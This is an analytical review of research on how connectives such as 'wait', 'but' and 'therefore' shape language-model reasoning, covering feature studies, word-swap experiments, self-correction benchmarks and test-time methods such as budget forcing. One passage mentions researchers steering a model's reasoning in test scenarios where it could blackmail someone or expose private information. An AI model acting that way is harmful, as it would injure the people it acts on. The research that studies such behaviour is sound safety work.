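The text before a "wait" can make the word more likely only through the model's activations. Two groups have looked for the parts responsible by breaking activations down into "features", patterns that tend to be active on recognisable kinds of text. A feature might respond to the end of a calculation, for example, or make a particular word more likely.

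In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They extracted 32,768 features from one layer near the middle of the network and cut off reasoning traces immediately before a "wait". For each feature, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would change if they set that feature to zero. They used these estimates to identify the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

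The features that raised it were mostly active where the model was backtracking, often on the word "wait" or "But". The features that lowered it were more varied. Some were active on a final answer or on the full stop at the end of a line of reasoning, and others were active where the model went back to an earlier step.

To test what the features do, the researchers strengthened or reversed one at a time while the model worked on a problem about finding three primes that add up to 100. Depending on the feature, the model restarted from its initial approach, repeated that it didn't know, recalled irrelevant facts or concluded. One feature led it to conclude when strengthened and to try again when reversed. Strengthening many of the "wait" features made the model write "wait" over and over, so those features may encode little more than the word.

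The steering examples all come from that one problem, so they are only suggestive. A follow-up on 100 mathematics problems tested four features, strengthening each for the first 100 tokens. Accuracy was 81% without steering. It stayed between 79% and 84% with the three features that lower the probability of "wait", and fell to 61% with the one that raises it. All four features made responses 21% to 45% longer, so a feature that makes "wait" less likely at one position doesn't necessarily shorten the reasoning.

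In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied what reasoning training adds to a model by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained from it. For each layer, they trained a small adapter to reproduce the difference between the two models' MLPs. The base model's MLPs plus the adapters behaved much like the reasoning model, and every feature in an adapter corresponded to something training had changed.

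The researchers traced one "Wait" in detail. After about 1,100 tokens on an AIME problem, the model had correctly concluded that the sum of two number bases was 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait". Features that directly promote hesitation words contributed most to this prediction. These features relied on information from the base model and on other features active only on the formatting around the user's prompt. The answer "70" contributed almost nothing, and the researchers found no adapter features for checking the answer or expressing uncertainty about it.

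This looks more like a reflex than a response to a suspected mistake. A reflex would also explain some of the "recall" waits that follow a correct answer. But the adapters cover only the changes in the MLPs. The base model might already do some checking, and the researchers did not break down training's changes to attention.

To test the circuit, Hu and colleagues gathered all 4,812 adapter features that promoted "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" and all 811 that responded to prompt formatting, together about 2.5% of the total.

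| Change to the model with adapters | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 |
| Remove both groups of features | 0.5 |
| Start without adapters, add only the formatting features | 0.2 |
| Start without adapters, add only the hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Start without adapters, add both groups | 5.5 |

The drop to 0.5 is partly expected, because the researchers had selected most of these features for promoting hesitation words. The formatting features are more surprising, because they do almost nothing alone, yet the hesitation features produce the normal rate only with them. This may be because the formatting features signal throughout the response that the model is in its reasoning mode.

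Removing both groups also roughly halved the length of responses. On one set of competition problems, the average fell from about 7,200 tokens to 3,200. Accuracy held up on three of the four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the hardest, AIME 2025. Suppressing the same features in the original reasoning model also shortened responses, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. Much of this model's hesitation was therefore unnecessary on easier problems, though some of it may have helped on the hardest ones.

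## What happens when one connective in a line of reasoning is replaced

The most direct test of a connective is to replace it and see whether the answer changes. Park and Lei did this on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles whose clues determine facts such as who lives in which house. A model solved each puzzle by greedy decoding. The researchers then replaced one connective in the model's reasoning with a random one from their list and recorded whether the final answer was correct.

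### Fragility and repair

| Answer before the swap | Correct after | Incorrect after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 23.4% | 16.3% | 39.7% |
| Incorrect | 9.8% | 50.5% | 60.3% |
| Total | 33.2% | 66.8% | 100% |

These are percentages of all traces. Dividing by the row totals gives the two rates that Park and Lei emphasise:

fragility = 16.3 / (23.4 + 16.3) = 41.1%

repair = 9.8 / (50.5 + 9.8) = 16.2%

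Replacing one connective with a random one made about two in five correct traces incorrect and about one in six incorrect traces correct. Many of these changes cancelled out, and overall accuracy fell by 6.5 points, from 39.7% to 33.2%.

Park and Lei conclude from the gap between the fragility and repair rates that many more connectives derail a trace than correct one. But base rates alone could produce such a gap. Suppose a puzzle has six possible answers, like the example in their prompt, and a disturbed model switches to another answer at random. It has a one in five chance of reaching the correct answer if it started with a wrong one, but any switch away from the correct answer is an error. If the model switches equally often in both cases, fragility will be five times the repair rate, whatever caused the switches, compared with a measured ratio of about 2.5.

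They also call 16.2% a lower bound on what better-chosen connectives could repair. This assumes that the new connective caused the repairs, but any small change might have corrected some of the repaired traces.

### Swaps within the same class

For a more controlled test, Park and Lei used deductive problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were difficult for earlier models. They compared three kinds of single-token replacement.

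| Replacement | Correct traces derailed |
|---|---|
| A connective with a random connective | 22.8% |
| A connective with another from the same class | 21.7% |
| Another high-entropy token with a random token | 13.0% |

Replacing a connective with another from the same class did almost as much damage as replacing it at random. If a connective matters because of the relation it marks, replacements from the same class should do much less damage than random ones.

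Most of the random swaps changed the relation. The list has more than 120 connectives in ten classes, and the largest class has 22, so at least about five in six random swaps would change the class if the researchers drew evenly from the list. After adjusting for swaps that kept the class, the rate for those that changed it is about 23%. Changing the relation therefore added little more than one percentage point to the damage, so the damage looks more like an effect of disturbing a sensitive position than of changing the meaning.

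However, the classes are so broad that a swap within one can reverse what a sentence claims. "Before" and "after" are both temporal, "if" and "unless" are both conditional, and "because" and "therefore" are both causal. A swap can also break the grammar, as when "due to" replaces "therefore". The 21.7% includes such cases along with swaps between true synonyms, so a test limited to pairs like "but" and "however" might find much less damage.

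The sample is also too small to rule out some effect of meaning. A model with 75% accuracy would solve about 750 of the 1,000 problems. If each condition covered that many correct traces, the margin of error on the 1.1-point difference would be about 4 points either way. The 9.8-point gap between random connectives and other tokens is much too large to be chance at that sample size.

The difference in damage between random tokens and plausible connectives still needs a fair control. A nonsensical token is easier for the model to disregard as a slip, whereas "unless" in place of "therefore" leaves a readable sentence that takes the reasoning in a different direction. Plausible connectives could therefore do more damage, even though random tokens might be expected to. The two kinds of token may also tend to occur at different points in a trace, and an edit near the end has less reasoning left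 to disrupt.

Changing a token other than a connective can matter just as much in individual cases. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three school mathematics problems on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went wrong after a comma, a full stop or the word "The". In one problem, the model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma and left the birthday host out of its count. When the researchers reduced the model's preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, counted the host and got the right answer.

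Connectives may stand out partly because they are easy to swap for other words. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measured how each token's probability in a trace changed when the prompt contained extra information, such as a correct or incorrect solution. "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore" were among the tokens whose probability changed most, both upwards and downwards. The direction of the change did not show whether a token was helpful or harmful.

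### Which swaps repaired wrong answers

Park and Lei anticipated the objection that they were only shuffling synonyms. Their reply is that successful repairs came mostly from changes of relation. In Gemma-3-4b-it, the four transitions with the highest repair rates on the BIG-Bench Hard problems all replaced a causal connective:

| Class of the new connective | Example | Incorrect traces repaired |
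|---|---|---|
| Instantiation | "for example" | 38.6% |
| Analogy | "similarly" | 32.9% |
| Condition | "unless" | 27.2% |
| Contrast | "but" | 26.9% |

Causal connectives were also the ones replaced in 61.0% of repairs that changed the connective's class. Park and Lei think a word like "therefore" had committed the model too early, and that replacing it with a connective like "for example" or "unless" steered the model away from the mistake.

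This is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Most random swaps change the class, so most repaired swaps would be ones that changed it, even if class made no difference. Park and Lei do not give the repair rate for swaps within a class, which is needed for comparison. The 61.0% is also hard to interpret because we don't know what share of the swapped connectives were causal. If that share was also 61%, causal connectives were no easier to repair than others.

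The four rates are also the highest among up to 90 possible transitions between ten classes. Suppose every transition had a true repair rate of 20% and the researchers tried each one 20 times. At least one would reach 40% or more by luck about 95% of the time. Larger samples would make this less likely, so readers need the sample sizes to interpret the rates.

If replacing a causal connective with one from another class does improve a model's reasoning, the reason may simply be that the model writes more before answering, rather than that the new connective marks a better relation. "Therefore" often comes just before an answer, but an answer would be awkward right after "for example", so the model has to write something else first. That extra working may help it find its mistake. An experimenter could test this by replacing "therefore" with a neutral phrase that delays the answer without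 marking a new relation.

### How often answers change without a change of wording

Tiny rounding differences can change a model's answer even under greedy decoding, which should give the same answer each time. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. When the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

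On 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got 27 right in BF16 and 28 in FP16. The totals are almost the same, but 9 problems were right only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. Applying the earlier formulas to the switch from BF16 to FP16 gives:

fragility = 9 / 27 = 33%

repair = 10 / 73 = 14%

These figures are not far below the 41.1% and 16.2% on ZebraLogic, even though no words were changed. The model and the test were different, so one set of figures can't simply be subtracted from the other. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was right much more often and used its normal chat format, switched between right and wrong on only 2% of problems. The background rate evidently varies a lot, so it has to be measured on the same model and the same problems as the swaps.

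Rounding is a problem for long reasoning traces too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on competition mathematics and found that over 90% of its greedy outputs differed between system configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% when using 32-bit numbers.

An unedited rerun on the same machine and in the same format would normally be identical, so rounding need not have caused any of the changes that Park and Lei recorded. But rounding shows how often an answer can change after a meaningless disturbance. Their 13.0% for other tokens is a rough background rate for BIG-Bench Hard, but they have no equivalent for ZebraLogic, the source of the most striking figures.

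Researchers could test the effect of replacing a connective by resampling the reasoning that follows the original connective, a near-synonym and a connective that marks a different relation. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that single traces are inadequate for causal claims, because a reasoning model could have produced many others from the same prompt.

They also found that new text has more effect when the model could plausibly have written it. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose private information, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or similar ideas into its reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on the final decision. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects. The sentences from elsewhere often didn't fit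 the reasoning, and the model ignored or soon overwrote them.

A connective drawn at random from a list of more than 120 will usually be one the model would almost never write there. Random swaps may therefore understate the effect of a plausible alternative, or mainly measure how a model responds to an odd sentence. Swapping only among connectives to which the model assigns a reasonable probability would be closer to the choice it makes when generating text.

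### Single words in the prompt

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, found effects of a similar size from single words in the question. They let a model answer, measured how strongly each word of the prompt influenced the response, and asked the model whether the response depended on the most influential words. They then blocked later tokens from attending directly to the most influential word that the model had judged irrelevant, and generated the response again. The blocked words were mostly connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations.

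On the GSM8K questions where a word was blocked, the block changed 23.0% of final answers. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 81.2% for Qwen-3.5-4B. Blocking a randomly chosen candidate word instead raised it only to 73.5%, though gains and losses may have cancelled out. Gemma-3-12B improved much less, from 86.5% to 87.8%.

Small words outside the reasoning trace can also change answers, which makes it harder to treat connectives within it as uniquely fragile. The choice of word also made a large difference to accuracy in the smaller model, which suggests that different disturbances don't all have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an improvement after blocking a word doesn't prove that the word was irrelevant to the question.

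### Recovery from larger disturbances

In reasoning models, inserting a false statement or a paragraph of unrelated text mostly doesn't do much more damage than replacing one connective, which can derail two in five correct traces. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited correct traces from nine reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Their seven kinds of edit included random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph, a wrong reasoning step and a made-up mathematical fact.

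The researchers sampled eight continuations after each edit and counted the model as robust if at least five were correct. Most models scored close to the maximum for robustness on mathematics, science and logic problems, with the logic problems taken from BIG-Bench Hard. Early edits did more damage than late ones. In one comparison, with edits made 30% of the way through the reasoning, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered in 65.3% of cases and QwQ-32B in 99.3%. When QwQ-32B continued the small model's edited reasoning, it recovered in 97.1% of cases. Recovery apparently depended much more on which model continued the reasoning than on the text it was given.

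Paraphrasing the trace did the most consistent damage. Expressions of doubt fell from 15.3% of sentences in ordinary traces to 7.6% after the paraphrased part, and most models wrote much shorter traces. So wording can matter even when the meaning stays the same, which fits the damage from swapping connectives within a class. But paraphrasing changed the style of the whole preceding trace, whereas a swap changes only one connective.

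These results don't contradict Park and Lei outright. A model counts as robust if at least five of its eight continuations are correct, so it can drop from eight to five, a substantial loss, and still qualify. Every model had already solved the problems, so few answers would have been borderline. Also, none of the seven edits changed a connective. A model can check and reject a false fact, but it may not recognize a misplaced "for example" as a mistake.

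Model size probably explains much of the difference. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems, with and without a planted arithmetic error. The error lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, the model whose repair rates Park and Lei measured, from 95% to 39%. Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points and GPT-4o-mini lost 25. Eight models lost 8 points or less, and two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, lost nothing.

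Another of their tests, which comes closer to forcing a connective, removed steps from a solution and ended it with "Therefore, the answer is:" to push the model to conclude too soon. Ministral 3B lost 15 points and Ministral 8B lost 10, but most large models lost none. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 went back and worked out the missing steps before answering. A premature "therefore" evidently constrains capable models much less, though this test also changed more than the connective, since it removed steps.

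### When the position of the answer explains the damage

Researchers who corrupt a trace can also mistake where the answer is written for where the model worked it out. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this by giving models complete solutions to GSM8K problems with errors in the first, middle or last third. Errors in the last third reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points, while earlier errors had almost no effect. These solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and when Garcia removed that line, errors in the last third reduced accuracy by only 4 points.

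Garcia then varied the reasoning and the final line separately:

| Reasoning | Correct final line | Wrong final line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% right | 40% right |
| Wrong | 95% right | 2% right |

The final line mattered far more than the reasoning before it, mainly in smaller models. In related tests with correct reasoning and a wrong final line, Mistral-7B followed the wrong line 98% of the time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B 1% of the time.

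*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) removed every sentence that declared the answer and found that copying the answer did not account for the main gain from supplying a trace. When the researchers swapped the cues to favour a wrong answer, the model followed them only about 6% to 8% of the time.

The problem applies less directly to Park and Lei, because the model regenerates the text after a swapped connective. But a trace may state its answer and then check it. A swap after the answer has little chance of changing the outcome, unlike a swap just before it. If connectives tend to occur before the answer and the control tokens after it, connectives will seem to have a larger effect than they do. Matching connectives and control tokens by their distance from the first statement of the answer would remove this difference.

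### Three ways to intervene at connectives

Park and Lei also tried to improve reasoning by influencing the choice of connective, in three ways.

**Steering** changes the model's activations just before a connective. The researchers took worked solutions from another dataset and calculated, for each connective in them, which change to the activations would most increase its probability. They scaled these directions to equal length, averaged them into a single vector v, and added it to the activations h in the second-to-last layer:

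new h = h + 0.5v

Because v averages over many connectives, it probably makes connectives in general more likely and can do little to favour "but" over "therefore" where the argument requires "but".

**Branching** compares alternatives before the model commits to one. It starts when the most probable next token is a connective and at least two connectives are among the top 20. The model writes 20 tokens after each candidate, and the software keeps the one with the lowest value of

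(standardised average entropy) − (standardised average log probability).

This selects the continuation in which the model is most confident. A confident continuation can still be wrong.

**Targeted Transition Preference Optimization**, or TTPO, changes the model itself. It adapts direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model to prefer one response to another, and applies it to a single token. Let x be the text so far, c the preferred connective and r the rejected one. For a connective w, define

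s(w) = log(probability of w after x in the trained model) − log(probability of w after x in the original model).

The loss is

L = −log σ(β[s(c) − s(r)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to a difference between the two scores. Suppose "but" is the preferred connective, and the original model gives it a probability of 0.2 and "therefore" a probability of 0.4. Before training, both scores are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training moves both probabilities to 0.3, then s(but) = 0.41 and s(therefore) = −0.29. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.41. The loss doesn't depend on anything the model writes after the connective.

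To find preferred and rejected connectives, the researchers stopped at a connective in the model's reasoning on each ZebraLogic training puzzle and tried the model's own choice plus five random ones. They continued greedily from each to the end, then paired one that led to a right answer with one that led to a wrong answer. The missing baseline matters here too, because about 95% of puzzles would produce a pair even if the connective made no difference and each of the six continuations independently had a 40% chance of being right. Chance alone would then decide which connective was labeled "preferred". Real continuations from the same point are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but some of the training pairs are probably noise.

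The results were mixed. The researchers tested four models on ZebraLogic, BIG-Bench Hard and three other logic benchmarks. Averaging the five scores gives these changes from greedy decoding, in percentage points:

| Model | Steering | Branching | TTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12b-it | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +3.4 | +3.5 | +2.7 |
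| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, without BIG-Bench Hard | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

The large gains for Phi-4-reasoning-plus all come from BIG-Bench Hard, where greedy decoding scored 70.2% and the three methods scored between 86.4% and 92.5%. Beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once without regard to connectives, reached 91.3%. The greedy runs probably had some other problem, such as unfinished or badly formatted answers. Without that benchmark, all three methods slightly lowered the model's average score. Its largest drop was from 47.8% to 43.6%, with branching on LogiQA 2.0.

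Branching helped most on ZebraLogic with Gemma-3-4b-it, raising accuracy from 38.8% to 42.0%, or 16 more puzzles out of 500. It lowered all five scores for the larger Gemma model. TTPO raised the larger Gemma's ZebraLogic score from 53.2% to 55.6% but lowered Phi-4-reasoning-plus's from 60.8% to 58.4%, even though the training used puzzles of the same kind. Combining methods didn't reliably help either. With TTPO and branching together, the smaller Gemma model scored 39.2% on ZebraLogic, lower than with either method alone.

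The methods use little extra compute, however. On ZebraLogic, branching with Gemma-3-4b-it processed 1.18 times as many tokens as greedy decoding. Self-consistency, which samples five solutions and takes the most common answer, processed 2.90 times as many. Park and Lei report an average of 65.7% for their methods against 65.2% for self-consistency, but they picked the better of branching and TTPO for each benchmark after seeing the scores. Branching alone averages 65.4%. For Phi-4-mini-instruct, their best single method averages 62.5%, against 63.8% for self-consistency.

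## What happens when "wait", "but" or "however" is added or banned

Park and Lei replaced connectives that a model had already written. Other researchers have added a correction marker where the model would have stopped or continued without one, or have banned such markers entirely. Adding a marker can greatly improve accuracy, but banning markers often does little harm.

### The same error in two places

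*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error more readily when it comes from the user than when it appears in their own reply. In the "external error" version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds "The answer is 3." In the "internal error" version, the user only asks the question, and Tsui prefills the model's reply with "The answer is 3." before letting it continue.

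The benchmark has three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 problems from GSM8K with a mistake that GPT-4.1 introduced into the solution, and 448 harder mathematics problems with mistakes that language models had really made. For each set, Tsui calculated

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after internal errors / accuracy after external errors).

On the GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when an error came from an external source, but 1.9% of the time when the same error was in its own output. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. The average blind spot across 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Tsui separately tested Claude Sonnet 4, which had a blind spot of 41.4%.

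So models often leave an error uncorrected even when they have the knowledge to fix it. But the size of the gap between correcting external and internal errors depends heavily on the experiment's design. Tsui planted the errors, many of which the model would not have made itself. When Tsui took errors that three small models had made themselves and moved them into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The model also responds to an external error in a fresh reply, where it can solve the problem from the beginning, while after an internal "The answer is 3." the most natural continuation is to end the reply.

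### "Wait", "But" and "However" after an error

Tsui then added a single word after the internal error. "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. The other two words also worked, though less well. These are average accuracies for the 14 models:

| Text after the error | Trivial questions | GSM8K problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
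| "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the user's message instead | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

"But" and "however" had almost the same effect, as we would expect if what matters is the contrast they both mark. "Wait" worked better, especially on GSM8K problems. On the harder problems, it closed about 72% of the gap between internal and external errors.

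The comparison doesn't include a neutral word such as "Next" or "So". Any added word stops the model from ending its reply at that point, so a neutral word might have produced part of the improvement. Without that control, the figures don't separate the effect of marking a contrast or a correction from the effect of making the model continue.

Tsui also compared models that had "Wait" added with reasoning versions of the same models:

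| Model | Without "Wait" | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

For the Qwen3 models, the two versions are the same model with its reasoning mode off or on. Adding "Wait" nearly closed the gap between versions in five of the six cases. The test measures only recovery from a planted error, so it doesn't show that "Wait" can replace reasoning training in general. Tsui's limit of 1,024 tokens probably also lowered the scores of the reasoning versions, which normally write much longer traces.

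### How "Wait" might work inside the model

Perhaps "Wait" makes the model treat its own text as if someone else had written it. To test this, Tsui recorded activations at the last token of each error and calculated

d = average of (activations after an internal error − activations after the same external error).

Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. Subtracting it from the activations should move the model towards its state after an external error. Tsui tested this at layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B, scaling d by a factor α, where negative values subtract it. On the GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8% at α = −3 and 31.4% at α = −5. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect. Subtracting d also worked on the other two sets of problems, though in Qwen2.5-7B the effect on the trivial questions was too small to distinguish from chance.

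Adding "Wait" hardly shifted the activations along d. The shift was equivalent to an α of −0.09 in Llama and −0.01 in Qwen, far less than the steering needed, even though "Wait" produced large improvements in both models. Tsui concludes that the word works by a route nearly independent of steering, probably an association from pretraining between correction markers and text that reconsiders something. The association is a reasonable guess, but Tsui didn't test it. Tsui also measured the shift along only one direction at one layer, so "Wait" might still affect how the model handles authorship in other directions or layers.

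There is also reason to doubt that d explains most of the blind spot. At α = −1, steering moves the average activation at that position exactly to its value after an external error, but Llama's accuracy rose only to 3.4%, compared with 65.2% for real external errors. The large effects came from steering well past α = −1.

d also doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because moving an error into the user's message changes both its apparent author and its position in the conversation, as Tsui acknowledges. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which models received advice about a question after seeing an earlier answer to it. When the prompt repeated a correct answer with its full reasoning, the model tended to keep that answer despite wrong advice, whether the prompt presented it as the model's own or as a quotation. At least in that setting, seeing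 the reasoning mattered more than who had supposedly written it.

### A spectral theory of the effect

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) claim in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* to derive both the blind spot and the effect of "Wait" mathematically. They use a matrix for each step of generation to describe how a small disturbance in the model's activations changes from that step to the next. Multiplying these matrices gives a single matrix for the whole text. If its spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1, applying the matrix repeatedly shrinks every disturbance towards zero.

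They claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also define a marker's sensitivity, κ, as the size of the disturbance it causes divided by the sum of that size and the size of the existing activations. According to their second theorem, a marker triggers self-correction exactly when

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

These two claims don't fit together. Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which makes the threshold −0.13. Since κ is never negative, every word would pass, including "therefore". They acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous when ρ is 1 or more, but their first theorem predicts a blind spot only in those cases. To recover Tsui's result, they set ρ to 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, and note that "Wait" has a κ of about 0.243. But their first theorem implies that a model with that ρ has no blind spot to remove. Passing a threshold also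 wouldn't explain why the reduction was 89.3%.

The proof also has a more basic error, which is that it derives that κ must be below the threshold but concludes that κ must be above it. The first theorem treats an external error as fixed text and an internal error as a disturbance in the activations, but in Tsui's experiment the experimenter supplied both as fixed text.

Petrova and Vejsiu also report an overall blind spot of 64.5% for four language models, but their separate figures for those models (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average 35.7%. The 64.5% matches Tsui's average for 14 models. Their theory therefore doesn't support or explain Tsui's findings.

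### Answers that were already right

Self-Correction Bench contains only wrong answers, so it can't show how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right one. In ordinary use, that matters as much as how many errors the word fixes. Let a be the model's accuracy before the marker, r the share of wrong answers that the marker corrects, and f the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − af.

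Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. If adding "Wait" corrects 80% of its errors, about the accuracy Tsui measured on the GSM8K problems, it raises overall accuracy as long as it changes fewer than 8.9% of right answers to wrong ones. If it corrects only 10% of errors, which may be more realistic for errors a model makes itself, the limit is 1.1%.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tested directly for false alarms by inserting "Wait," after correct steps and letting OLMo-3 models from different stages of training continue. Judges found that the word made every version, including the base model, more likely to revise the correct step. But an automatic check for changed values found no more changes after "Wait," than after the neutral "Next,".

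That check was unreliable. Another language model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes that the check had flagged, and the check had missed all 19 of the judged revisions that this model considered real changes of value. The researchers call the insertion test inconclusive. Even a real revision of one step may not change the final answer, since the tested model may later restore the original value.

The advice experiment in *Position Matters More Than Channel* shows why correction rates alone can mislead. On borderline questions, with no earlier answer in view, a short note giving the correct answer fixed 80.2% of wrong answers, while a short note giving a wrong answer spoiled 27.6% of right ones. With the model's own reasoning in view, the figures fell to 23.3% and 1.9%, so the model was harder both to correct and to mislead. "Wait" doesn't suggest a particular answer, so its effect could differ,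 but a marker that makes a model more willing to revise could easily fix more wrong answers and spoil more right ones.

### Forcing a reasoning model to continue

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) added "Wait" whether or not the model's answer was wrong, because in ordinary use nobody knows that in advance. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 reasoning traces and controlled the length of its reasoning with a method they call budget forcing. When the model tries to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end token and adds "Wait" instead. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", tries to stop, recounts after "Wait" and finds three. The software can also cut the reasoning short by inserting the end token.

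They compared several ways of making the model continue twice:

| When the model tries to stop | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Continue with no added word | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Add "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Add "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Add "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Making the model continue without adding a word lowered accuracy on MATH500 (competition math problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). This is close to the control that Tsui's comparison lacks, and it suggests that the added word does more than keep the model writing. But results differed little between the three words. The advantage of "Wait" on AIME was one question out of 30. On MATH500, adding "Wait" left the total number of correct answers unchanged, so any corrected errors were offset by an equal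 number of correct answers that became wrong.

Repeating "Wait" more times raised the number of correct answers on AIME from 15 to 17 (56.7%), but accuracy levelled off at six repetitions. Blocking the end token too often could also send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the same model improved with the fourth "Wait" and got worse with the fifth. According to that analysis, most of the apparent relation between length and accuracy comes from the drop in accuracy when reasoning is cut short, rather than from any gain when it is extended.

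Results on other models are also mixed. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a test that added "Wait", "Alternatively", "But hold on" and "But wait" in rotation. One 7-billion-parameter model performed well with up to six additions but slightly worse with eight, while the performance of a version trained differently declined throughout. The benefit of an added marker evidently depends on the model's training and on how many have already been added.

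### Adding "wait" early and stopping later

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *ALPHAONE*, spread the additions over the reasoning instead of saving them for the end. They first estimate how long the model normally reasons, using ten sample questions, and multiply this length by a constant α (unrelated to Tsui's). Up to that point, the software may insert "wait" after each paragraph break, with a probability of

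p = 1 − (tokens written so far) / (α × normal length).

The normal length was 3,303 tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the AMC 2023, a mathematics competition. With α at 1.4, the insertions of "wait" become steadily rarer and stop after about 4,600 tokens. After that, the software replaces any "wait" the model writes with the token that ends the reasoning.

Across six tests of mathematics, programming and science, AlphaOne raised the average accuracy of three models by 4.7 to 6.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 to 1.5 points for budget forcing. Much of AlphaOne's benefit depends on its second stage. On the AMC, the full method raised the small model's accuracy from 57.5% to 70.0%, but without the second stage accuracy fell to 47.5%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 90.0% with the full method and fell to 75.0% without the second stage.

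All responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, and the small model averaged 7,280 on AIME even without added words. Ending the reasoning probably helped it answer before reaching the limit. The insertions seem to contribute too, since inserting "wait" at only about a tenth of paragraph breaks gave poor results.

The choice of word mattered more here than in Tsui's test. The small model solved 23 of the 40 AMC problems with no added word, 29 with "Hmm", 28 with "Wait" or "Alternatively", 26 with "Then", 24 with "But" and 22 with "However". The differences between words are small, and "Then" gave more than half the gain of "Wait" even though it doesn't signal a correction. Still, "But" and "However" did much worse than their results after planted errors would suggest.

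One plausible reason is that Tsui added these words after something false, where an objection made sense, while AlphaOne inserts them after paragraph breaks whether or not anything is wrong. "However" after a correct step has to be followed by an objection, and there may be none to make, while "Hmm" can be followed by almost anything. If this explanation is right, contrastive connectives are useful mainly after errors.

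Zhang and colleagues also replaced the first word after a paragraph break with "Wait" and measured attention in the small model's last layer. The share of attention on earlier reasoning rose at all seven places they tested, by 2 to 9 percentage points. At the eighth paragraph break, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%, while attention to the question fell from 8.6% to 7.6%.

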